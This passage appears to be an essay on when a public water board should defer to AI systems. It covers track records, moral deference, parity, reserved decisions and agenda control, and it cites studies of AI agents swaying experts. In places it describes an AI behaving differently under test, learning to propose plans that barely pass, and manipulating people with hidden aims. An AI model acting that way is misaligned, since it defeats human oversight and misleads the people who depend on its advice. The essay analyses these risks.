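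The board can spend some of its time and money investigating those 340, for instance by drilling boreholes. It has good reason to do so when the machine predicts that the dyke will hold and the engineer does not. Keren notes that Raz's argument works if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. With dykes, however, trusting a weak one is far worse than rebuilding a sound one.

Now suppose the engineer dug a trench at this spot last summer and found a layer of peat that the soil survey had missed. With evidence like this she is right 95% of the time, as in the last column. She and the machine disagree on 140 questions, and the machine is right on only 45 of them, or 32%, so she should overrule it. Even 32% is probably too high, because it assumes that the machine is still right 90% of the time when the peat under a dyke is missing from its data.

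It is hard to know when the last column applies. If her evidence is as good as she thinks, overruling the machine raises her accuracy from 90% to 95%. If it is no better than usual, overruling the machine lowers her accuracy from 90% to 70%. The possible loss is four times the possible gain, so overruling raises her accuracy on average only if her evidence really is special in more than 80% of the cases in which she thinks it is. Meehl doubted that clinicians could tell a real exception from a hunch that reliably. The peat is a better reason than a hunch because a colleague can go and look at it. Lange also suggests giving the new evidence to the system and asking for another assessment. This could settle many disagreements, provided the system does not just change its answer to agree with whoever is asking.

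These figures depend on the mistakes being independent, which they often won't be. For example, the engineer and the machine may both rely on the same faulty soil survey. In the extreme case, the engineer is wrong every time the machine is. They then agree on 800 of the 1,000 questions and are right on 700 of those, or 87.5%, which is slightly lower than the machine's overall accuracy. The machine is right on all 200 questions where they disagree.

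### How anyone knows that a judge is better

In practice, the engineers have to estimate figures like 90% and 70% from a *track record*, meaning how a judge's earlier judgements on similar questions turned out. A high score alone is not enough to justify deferring to a judge. If 99 out of 100 stretches of dyke are sound, a program that always answers "sound" is right 99% of the time but never identifies the unsound stretch.

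*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what she says because she is an authority. The engineers can ease this tension by first scoring the system on many cases whose outcomes they know, and later relying on that score in a case whose outcome they cannot know.

A good score is stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. Suppose the system has predicted 300 times that a pump would cope with the rain, and has been right every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is just under 5%, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below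 about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A failure rate below 1% may be good enough for a pump that the board can repair the next morning, but the board would want a much lower rate for a dyke in front of a town. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They may not have even one relevant trial. If the dykes have to withstand a storm that comes once in 1,000 years on average, a century of river records has a 90% chance of not containing one. Three hundred correct forecasts for ordinary winters are little evidence of how the system would perform in that storm. Counting each village as a separate trial would not help, because one error about a storm could spoil the forecasts for all the villages in its path.

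The rule of three also assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the ones in the trials. A forecast for a new type of flood gate fails this condition, the first of Lange's four. The engineers may not be able to tell how different a gate can be before the trials stop being a guide to it. A gate of twice the usual width might fail only in familiar ways, or in a way that no narrower gate has. This problem will come up often with AI systems that search a very large number of designs, because finding unusual ones is much of their value.

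The rule of three does not work for a judge that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 300 laboratory tests would not have revealed it. An AI system could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good answers in situations that looked like tests. The rule would then limit its failure rate in tests but not in use. The engineers could disguise the tests as ordinary work or score the ordinary work itself, but they would have to wait decades to score a forecast for the rest of the century.

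Lange concludes that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. He says narrow medical-imaging systems come close, if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. These systems are used for the same kind of question over and over, and doctors often learn the true answer within months.

### Satisfied users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on users' own reports of whether a system has served them well when outcomes are slow to arrive or hard to see. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each person about what to trade and at what price, and the agents then bargained with one another without consulting anyone. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus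 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

In the mixed runs, people with the stronger agent completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

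The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked their results from all four runs before learning which one counted. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

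This was a small pilot with volunteers from one company. The preference for Opus was not statistically significant, but with only 28 people the study could easily have missed a real one. A deal can also feel fair without being the best available, and a couple of dollars may not matter much to people glad to get rid of a bicycle. Even so, more than a third of these people preferred the weaker agent's result when they could see both side by side. People who live behind a new dyke will never see the flood damage that another plan would have prevented, so their satisfaction would be even weaker evidence that the board had a good adviser.

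### Are human experts any less opaque?

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people demand transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that they could accept an opaque system if they had another way to establish this. Ross points out that laypeople already rely on reasoning they cannot follow. They leave their homes because a meteorologist has forecast a hurricane, and they accept a diagnosis that they could fully understand only with something like a doctor's training. People who refuse to defer to any opaque system, whatever its record, also lose the benefits of some useful ones, because the speed and capacity that make some AI systems opaque also make them useful.

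Ross places this in a wider dispute about double standards. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed regulations would demand more transparency from AI systems than people normally demand of each other, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may be a double standard, but that the higher standard for AI is appropriate.

Lange replies to the comparison that human experts share a way of reasoning with their colleagues. Even when an expert does not give her reasons, others can partly reconstruct them, which they cannot do with many AI systems. This seems the most important difference. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient but not to other doctors, who can spot her mistakes, give evidence against her and have her struck off. The patient relies on them as well as on her. The flood model is opaque to the engineers too, and perhaps to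 its developers, so there may be nobody who can check it in the same way.

Human experts cannot always explain their judgments to colleagues either, so AI systems differ from them only in degree. A radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow on a scan worries her, and her colleagues then have to judge her by how often such worries have proved right. They could judge a machine the same way. Being unable to follow a machine's reasoning is therefore not enough reason to refuse to defer to it, but it removes one way of finding errors, and the machine's track record has to make up for that. A chess program's record is easily good enough, while a flood model's is not, at least for the worst storms.

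Lange also says that AI systems, unlike human experts, do not hesitate or show self-doubt. This is no longer true of many systems, which state how confident they are and print long chains of reasoning. But the engineers have had years to learn what a human colleague's hesitation means. To rely on an AI system's signals, they would need evidence that the system is right more often when it reports high confidence, and that the printed reasoning produced the answer.

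Human experts also make different mistakes from one another. If fifty water boards rely on their own engineers, one engineer's mistake endangers one stretch of river, but if all fifty buy the same flood model, one error in it could endanger all fifty stretches in the same storm. A model that replaces fifty engineers may therefore need a better record than any of them to be as safe to rely on.

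## Choices that turn on values

Suppose the water board did have a flood model with a record so good that everyone accepts its forecasts. Two of the 100 plans cost the same, and nobody is likely to drown with either. In the worst storm, the first plan keeps 400 homes dry but lets water into the town's historic quarter, with its medieval church and market hall. The second keeps the quarter dry but protects only 90 of those homes.

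The choice depends on whether saving the old quarter matters more than keeping 310 homes from flooding. A better model might change that number to 280, which could sway a member who was nearly undecided, but it cannot determine how many flooded homes the quarter is worth. If the engineers count all damage in money, they will get a ranking, but only by assuming that repair costs measure what people would lose. A fourteenth-century roof cannot be replaced the way a kitchen can, so its repair cost would understate the loss.

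Better forecasts settle some disputes that look moral. Members may favour the quarter because they expect flooded families to be home within a month, and some will change their minds if they learn it will take a year. The board can identify disagreements about values by asking members to suppose that every forecast is correct and seeing what they still disagree about.

### Taking a moral view on another's word

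The board could ask an AI system which plan is morally better and adopt its answer. Philosophers call this moral deference, and they have mostly discussed it between people. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses the example of someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Philosophers disagree about "pure" moral testimony, where she believes a friend who says that eating meat is wrong but gives no reasons. Nobody objects if she takes the friend's word that animals can suffer, or if she weighs the friend's moral arguments.

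Deferring to someone else on a moral question seems strange. Sarah McGrath presented this as a problem for moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers whatever anyone believes, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If such answers exist, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a doctor. Cory Davia and Michele Palmira suggest in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference seems strange because the adviser is usually a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If they are right, it should seem less strange when the adviser is better placed to judge.

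Hills thinks that something would be lost even then. A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a new but similar case. These abilities take practice, and people can't acquire them from a one-line verdict. A board member who knows only that she should "save the homes" will not know what to do if the engineers then discover a nursing home in the historic quarter. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to do so was right does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth.

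Robert Howell, who wrote about an imaginary app called Google Morals, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but worries that a borrowed judgement may have no connection to a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. Hills replies that a person's own intuitions can be just as disconnected, and that a borrowed judgement may be the first step towards a better character.

Others defend moral deference outright. Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) argues that it is no more problematic than deference on other matters. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he cannot see why. Enoch (2014, *A defense of moral deference*) argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk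 of doing wrong, so they must sometimes defer to someone who judges better. In his view, someone who refuses exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged so that she can make up her own mind.

Enoch's argument seems especially strong for a public body. The families in the 310 homes have much more reason to care whether the decision is right than whether the members' votes have moral worth. Hills also accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow someone else's, and she describes deference as usually less than ideal rather than always unacceptable.

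But the argument works only if the board knows that the adviser is better. The engineers can test a flood model against past floods, but they cannot use flood records to test whether the quarter was worth 310 homes. Hills points out that the adviser needs to be right only about this question, and that doubts about moral reliability apply to one's own judgement too. Both points are fair, but neither gives the board a way to measure an AI system's moral accuracy, so it cannot make the kind of calculation that justified deferring on facts.

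*Moral Deference*, a version of Enoch's argument, also suggests that people are uneasy about relying on any opaque evidence in morality, not just testimony. He explains this by the emotions that accompany moral judgements, which respond to particular things, such as a family standing in a flooded kitchen, and not to the bare fact that something is wrong. If he is right, it helps a great deal for an AI system to give its reasons. Members who weigh those reasons and come to agree with them are no longer deferring, and they gain much of the understanding that Hills values. They could still be misled if the system argues well for a bad conclusion.

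### How people rate moral advice from AI

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 Americans rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, people rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults rated moral assessments without knowing at first that an AI system had written some of them. They rated the assessments by GPT-4, an earlier model, above those by people on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

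These studies suggest that people would readily accept moral advice from an AI system. They do not show that the advice was right, because the researchers had no known correct answers to compare it with. A rater who marks advice as "correct" is saying that she agrees with it, and she may agree because it is fluent, tactful or close to what she already thought.

Another experiment shows that people's acceptance of advice is weak evidence that the advice is right. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for and sometimes against. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, whose judgements tended to follow it even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without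 the advice. If the dilemma has a right answer, the advice led some of these people away from it, and most did not notice its influence.

The board could test an AI adviser for inconsistency by describing the same two plans in different words or swapping their order. It could also check whether the adviser raises points that members had missed but recognise as important once they hear them. A bad adviser may fail these tests, but it could also pass the consistency test by giving the same wrong answer each time.

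### Parity

All this assumes that one plan is better and that the difficulty is finding out which. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices are hard for another reason. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains her view with a choice between careers as an accountant and a musician. Accounting offers more financial security and music more artistic pleasure, and neither career seems better overall. They are not equally good either, because if they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accounting the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Chang says the careers are on a par. *Parity* is a relation between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

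The same test works on the flood plans. Suppose a member thinks neither plan is better, and the engineers then find a way for the first plan to protect one more home. If she had thought the plans exactly equal, she should now prefer the first. If she still thinks neither is better, this may be a case of parity.

Chang distinguishes two ways to choose between options on a par. People can drift, which means taking one option without endorsing anything about it. Or they can commit, which means putting their will behind some feature of an option and so giving themselves a new reason to choose it. A town commits in this sense when it decides to be a place that keeps its old buildings, whatever it must give up.

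In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) considers what an AI system can add under ideal conditions, where it draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. The system can serve as a coin toss for someone who drifts. For someone who commits, it can prompt reflection or suggest a reason that she then adopts as her own. But if she adopts an option merely because the system recommends it, she has not committed to it. Kozlovski warns more strongly that people who delegate their hard choices would become "marionettes".

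Villiger adds that an AI system learning from behaviour would have trouble detecting parity. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always liked it better, while someone who drifts may alternate between them, as if she did not care. The system may therefore report a preference, or indifference, where people still have to choose what to value. He suggests programming systems to flag cases in which the values differ in kind, neither option is better in every respect, and the data fit several explanations.

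The best reply is that people are poor at telling parity from ignorance. Villiger himself lists three rival explanations of hard choices: people may not know something relevant, words like "better" may be vague, or the values may not be comparable at all. If ignorance is the explanation, more information can reveal that one option was better all along. A board member who thinks the plans are on a par may not know how often old buildings survive a flood with minor damage. It makes sense for the board to get the best forecasts first and consider commitment only if the choice is still hard. If the plans really are on a par, drifting is not irrational, so the board could leave the choice to a coin or a machine without making a mistake. But the town would then lose its part in deciding what sort of place it is, and that loss matters more when the choice affects a historic quarter than when it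 is between two makes of pump.

### Transformative choices

Some choices are hard because people cannot know beforehand what an outcome would be like for them. L. A. Paul calls these choices transformative. The usual example is becoming a parent, which may also change what people care about. Moving the village could be transformative for its residents. They do not know what life in the new place will be like, and after ten years there they may want different things.

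People facing a transformative choice might naturally ask an AI system to predict how they will feel. Villiger discusses a proposed "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails and posts, along with data about other people, to predict which treatment the patient would want. He argues that such a tool faces a dilemma in transformative choices. If it predicts from people who have already been through the experience, it uses their values rather than the patient's, but if it relies only on the patient's own past, none of the values it uses are about the new experience.

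Villiger argues that accuracy is not enough, wherever the data come from. Even accurate predictions would leave a person alienated from whoever she is about to become, and they would not determine how much weight she should give her present values and how much her future ones, which is a normative question.

Villiger is right about the weights, but they matter only when the two sets of values conflict. Suppose an accurate system predicts that the villagers would prefer moving by the values they have now, and also by the values they would have after the move. Then moving is the better choice however they weigh the two. The system only has to rank the options correctly, not measure how much better moving is, which he rightly thinks would be very difficult. It is also not irrational to learn about oneself from other people's experience, as patients do when they ask how others fared after an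 operation. The villagers could ask the people of Valmeyer in Illinois, most of whose town moved to higher ground after the Mississippi flood of 1993.

Accurate predictions could make some transformative choices rational, but there is little evidence yet that the predictions are accurate. Villiger's conclusion still holds where present and future values conflict.

### Letting a machine work out the criteria

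If people find it hard to say what they value, they could tell an AI system how to work it out. Nick Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to the opinion of a machine far more intelligent than people whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. He called the application of this principle to values *indirect normativity*. People who doubt that they can write down the right standard would specify a more abstract condition for it to satisfy, and leave the machine to find it.

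Bostrom had a good reason to prefer this to a direct list of values. People in earlier centuries were confident in moral views that now look appalling, and some of ours may look just as bad later. A powerful system with a fixed list would preserve the errors in it.

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted an AI to do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act only where these idealised wishes agree. He wanted to include everyone alive, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over whose wishes counted.

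The main objection, made by Seth Baum in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is that someone must still choose the procedure, and that this choice already depends on values. The system's designers must first decide whose views count, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. The water board would face all three decisions if it told its system to choose whatever the residents would want on reflection. For example, it would have to decide whether "residents" includes farmers upstream and children who will live behind the dyke in 2090.

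Even perfect knowledge of what people want does not determine how to combine it. Suppose a third plan gives partial protection to both the homes and the quarter, and the system knows exactly how 100 residents would rank all three:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Homes | Compromise | Quarter |
| 35 | Quarter | Compromise | Homes |
| 25 | Compromise | Quarter | Homes |

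If the board counts only first choices, Homes wins with 40. If it drops the plan with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes, Quarter beats Homes by 60 to 40. If it compares the plans two at a time, Compromise beats Homes by 60 to 40 and Quarter by 65 to 35. Each rule is reasonable, but they give different winners. Yudkowsky's condition that wishes must agree does not help much here, because if the machine does nothing when residents disagree, they keep the old dykes, which nobody chose.

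Indirect normativity can still be useful. People who disagree about the quarter may still agree on a voting rule, especially if they do so before they know which plan it favours. But choosing the rule is then a value judgement, so people should make it openly. If they leave the criteria vague, the system may apply its own defaults. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that language models carry values from their training and from corporate decisions, and that users who treat the output as neutral may adopt these values without noticing. They admit there is too little evidence to say how often people hand over their judgement in this way.

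### Stating preferences or showing them

The board also has to communicate its criteria to the system, either by writing them down or by providing a record of its past choices so the system can infer them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these methods in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which offered different sums of money with different probabilities. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. People had reason to write good instructions, because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

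The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the written instructions 71%, while guessing would have been right half the time. The difference between the agents is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. More strikingly, two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. But when an AI system wrote the instructions instead, they predicted people's choices about as well as the past choices did, so much of the problem lay in putting preferences into words.

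People also differed widely from the average. About half communicated better through their choices, a quarter through their instructions, and a quarter equally well through both. When asked which agent should choose for them, people picked the better one no more often than chance. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, a model from another company.

The experiment measured how well an agent predicted people's choices, not whether those choices were good. An agent that learns from past choices will also learn a person's mistakes, and it may misread a case of parity as a settled preference. Lotteries are also simple, because every outcome is a sum of money. A water board that has never had to choose between homes and a historic quarter has no past choices of that kind for an agent to learn from.

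The engineers could invent a few dozen pairs of plans that differ in homes saved, old buildings saved, cost and farmland lost, and members could choose between the plans in each pair. An AI system could then draft the rule that their choices seem to follow, and members could correct the draft. This would use both methods that Ellis and Huang tested, and members would see the criteria before any real plan depended on them. For example, if the draft showed that members had treated a village house as worth half as much as a town house, they could decide whether they had intended that.

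### Decisions reserved for people

A *reserved decision* is one that people keep for themselves no matter how well a machine would make it. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that judges, doctors and citizens should keep some decisions for themselves, even if an AI system would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. A judge already has a relationship with the defendant, as a doctor does with her patient. In Susienka's view, respect for a person facing life in prison requires a human to take responsibility for the sentence, understanding what it means for that person's life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. She holds that a judge who merely reports a machine's output does not bear it, and that a machine cannot, because it lacks self-awareness and shares none of the defendant's vulnerability.

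Susienka's argument instead concerns the people who hand over the decision. Judges who have to apply a harsh law to the person in front of them may start to ask whether the law is just. Citizens who take part in decisions keep a sense that their society is theirs to change. If machines take over these decisions, people may lose the habit of questioning laws and changing their society, as well as the ability to do so.

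The argument is persuasive when the machine and the judge would reach the same conclusion, as Susienka supposes. It leaves open how much accuracy people should give up to have a human decide. If judges wrongly jailed 100 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine wrongly jailed 50, reserving the decision for judges would put 50 more innocent people in prison, and many of them would probably prefer the machine. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have experienced biased courts might reasonably ask for an AI judge. She wants the public to decide which decisions to reserve for people.

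Her complaint that a machine judges a defendant by statistics about similar people is weaker, because human judges also generalise from earlier cases, often less accurately than a formula. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that such a right has a sound basis and suggested a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Human and machine judgment can be combined to some extent. A judge can use a machine's forecast of reoffending as evidence and still decide for herself what sentence is just, and tell the defendant why.

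On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because of its stakes. The statement was political, with no treaty or means of verification behind it, and it did not define human control. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles has formal authority over the launch, but perhaps little real authority. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Reserving only the launch decision for humans would not protect this kind of judgement about whether to believe a warning.

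High stakes are not enough to make a decision reserved. Kozlovski points out that people already let AI systems trade shares and drive cars, and that what matters more is the kind of values involved. Four considerations together give a usable test, and the board can apply it to each decision separately:

1. **Values.** Would informed people still disagree if they accepted every forecast? If so, and if the stakes are more than trivial, people should decide.
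2. **Checkability.** If the decision turns on facts, can someone check the answer before it does harm? If so, the board can delegate it and check.
3. **Reversibility.** If nobody can check the answer in advance, can the board undo the decision cheaply? If so, it can delegate it on trial.
4. **Stakes.** If the board can neither check nor undo it, how bad could a mistake be? If it could be very bad, people should keep the decision until the system has a relevant track record.

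| Decision | Depends on values? | Checkable in time? | Reversible? | Stakes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a replacement pump | No | Yes | Yes | Low | The system, with checks |
| Which grass to sow on the dyke | Slightly | Partly | Yes | Low | The system, unless residents object |
| Dyke height for an agreed level of safety | No | Partly | Hardly | High | The engineers, for now |
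| Which district to flood first in a storm | Yes | No | No | High | Members set the rule beforehand; the system applies it |
| Homes or historic quarter | Yes | No | No | High | Elected members |

Only the last two decisions are strictly reserved for people. The engineers keep the decision about dyke height because they cannot yet tell whether the system is good enough, and a better record would be a reason to hand it over. Keeping the decision lets them delay, add a safety margin or prefer a plan they can strengthen later, but it does not make their judgement more accurate than the system's.

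The storm is the difficult case because the decision depends on values and people have no time to make it. Members can settle most of it in advance by deciding, for example, that farmland floods before houses and that no district floods twice while another stays dry. They should also choose the rule for cases they did not foresee, such as keeping the gates where they are until the duty engineer answers, because that rule also affects who bears the risk.

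## Controlling which options are put forward

Even if elected members keep the choice between the homes and the historic quarter, they can choose only among the plans that reach them. Suppose the 100 residents who ranked three plans vote, and the plan with the most first choices wins. If all three plans are put forward, Homes wins with 40 votes. If Compromise is left out, its 25 supporters move to Quarter, which beats Homes by 60 to 40. If Quarter is left out instead, its 35 supporters move to Compromise, which also wins by 60 to 40. Whoever decides which plans to put forward can therefore make any of the three win without changing any resident's ranking.

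The water board's menu has already been through two cuts of this kind, one by the AI system and one by the engineers.

### What the right to decide is worth

The chair can refuse the plan that reaches her, but this may give her little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this happens in companies. Economists call someone who has work done for her the principal, and whoever does it the agent. A principal may have the right to overrule her agent but rarely use it, because the agent knows much more than she does. Here the board is the principal and the AI system is the agent.

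In the model, the possible projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one is so bad that building nothing is better than picking blindly. The principal learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes the project that scores best on its own measure. In the simplest version, this is also the principal's favourite with probability *a*, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. She accepts it, because her alternative is to build nothing. Leaving out what it costs to investigate, she can expect

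*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

This applies whenever the system's measure differs from the board's aims, for example because it counts only repair costs, even if the system has no desires. Suppose the engineers have a 10% chance of working out which plan is best, the system has a 90% chance, the plan the system ranks highest suits the board 60% of the time, and the right plan is worth 100.

| Who is informed | Chance | What the board does | Average worth | Contribution |
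|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board, with or without the system | 10% | Picks its own favourite | 100 | 10 |
| Only the system | 81% | Accepts the system's favourite | 60 | 48.6 |
| Neither | 9% | Builds nothing | 0 | 0 |

The board can expect 58.6, and in 81% of cases it adopts the system's favourite without being able to judge it.

If the board gives up its right to overrule, an informed system always gets its favourite, and the board's knowledge matters only when the system is uninformed. The board can then expect 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 55, so its formal authority is worth only 3.6. The right to overrule changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and their favourites differ, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 3.6% of cases.

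The board can also use the formula to decide where to direct its effort. Raising the engineers' chance of being informed from 10% to 20% adds 4.6, while raising the chance that the system's favourite suits the board from 60% to 70% adds 8.1. On these figures, the board gains more by stating its aims more clearly than by better informing its engineers, though the comparison would change if its aims were already clear.

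One assumption in the example is too optimistic, because an unsuitable flood plan may be much worse than no plan. If a good plan gains 100 and a bad one loses *L*, accepting a plan without examining it gains 60 − 0.4*L* on average, which is negative when *L* exceeds 150. An uninformed board should then refuse, unless one of the options is safe enough to accept unexamined.

Aghion and Tirole mainly wanted to explain why a principal might give up formal authority. An employee who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects, so a principal who interferes less may get better proposals. This is a weaker reason to give up authority to an AI system, which can run the same simulations whatever the board does with the results.

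### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

How far a proposal can depart from what people want and still be accepted depends on what happens if they reject it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), using a model in which an official proposes a level of public spending and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that they may like even less.

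Suppose the members would most like to raise the dyke by 1 metre, and dislike going too high as much as going too low by the same amount. If the fallback is the old dyke, they will accept any increase under 2 metres. A proposer who favours high dykes can get them to accept 1.9 metres, nearly twice what they want. If the fallback were a repair that raised the dyke by 0.8 metres, the same proposer could get no more than 1.2 metres. The proposer gains most when the fallback is terrible, so a board that waits until its dykes are close to failing will accept almost anything.

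The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model has to know what the voters will accept. An AI system that proposes plans to a board could estimate this from the members' past choices, which would also help it serve them. If its developers trained it on whether boards approved its plans, it might learn to propose plans that would only just pass, even though nobody intended that.

Members who can amend the proposal, or ask someone else for another, escape most of this. The chair cannot do either.

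### How often people follow an agent's favourite

In both models the chooser lacks either information or alternatives. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin studied people who had both, in a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. They had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), one was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per operating cost.

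For each choice, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour, without telling the analyst. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the agents had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and drop it if the evidence went against it. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement ranged from 81%, on which farms to include, to 92%, on how to measure productivity.

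Part of that 86% is coincidence. If the agent determined some choices and had no effect on the rest, it determined about 72% of all choices, and half of the remaining 28% matched its preference by chance. Analysts who had stated a preference beforehand were harder to sway, but they still switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

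They also did not reliably report the agent's influence. Mediafax reports that 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, while only 15% said where the arguments came from. In the survey afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel adds that the agent had swayed these people about as much as it swayed those who gave it more of the credit.

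The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it did not. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics (*p* = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach than in the usual two-sided test. By the time they made this recommendation, the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, so there was less room for argument.

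Both options in this trial were reasonable each time, so an analyst who went along with the agent gave up very little, and the results are not evidence that experts accept bad options. The researchers had also made the agents push harder than an ordinary agent might. Analysts who worked with the agent may even have done better than those who didn't. Three of the 50 who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it, although those 11 had less experience on average.

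Small concessions can still add up. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses, some of which may support expanding the programme while others do not. If the expert concedes most of these choices to the agent, it largely determines which analysis she carries out, even though she can defend every step. When the water board's system models the damage, it makes similar choices, such as how long to assume the gates will last.

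*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites both the trial and Aghion and Tirole's model to argue that formal authorisation by a human may not mean that a human made the decision. The paper focuses on AI companies, where people still set the main research directions and decide whether to release a model, but AI agents increasingly propose the experiments.

People also cannot count on noticing when an agent is working against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants who talked to agents with hidden aims rated the advice about as sound, informative and personal as did those who talked to a neutral agent.

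Handing the choice to a second AI system would not remove the influence of whoever writes the options either. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 language models on choices between pairs of products in more than 80,000 trials, varying the products and their presentation. These changes affected the models' choices more than people's, though the comparison included only 30 people. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested models on a game designed for people, in which players pay to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket. The game's designers can make one basket the default, suggest it or highlight it. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports that misleading prompts of this sort swayed the models far more than they sway people.

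### When the options are all alike

A list of 100 plans may contain far fewer than 100 different ideas. If 80 of the plans raise the dyke along the whole river and differ only in height and materials, the board has 21 different ideas to choose from. Language models tend to give answers that are common in their training data unless someone asks for variety.

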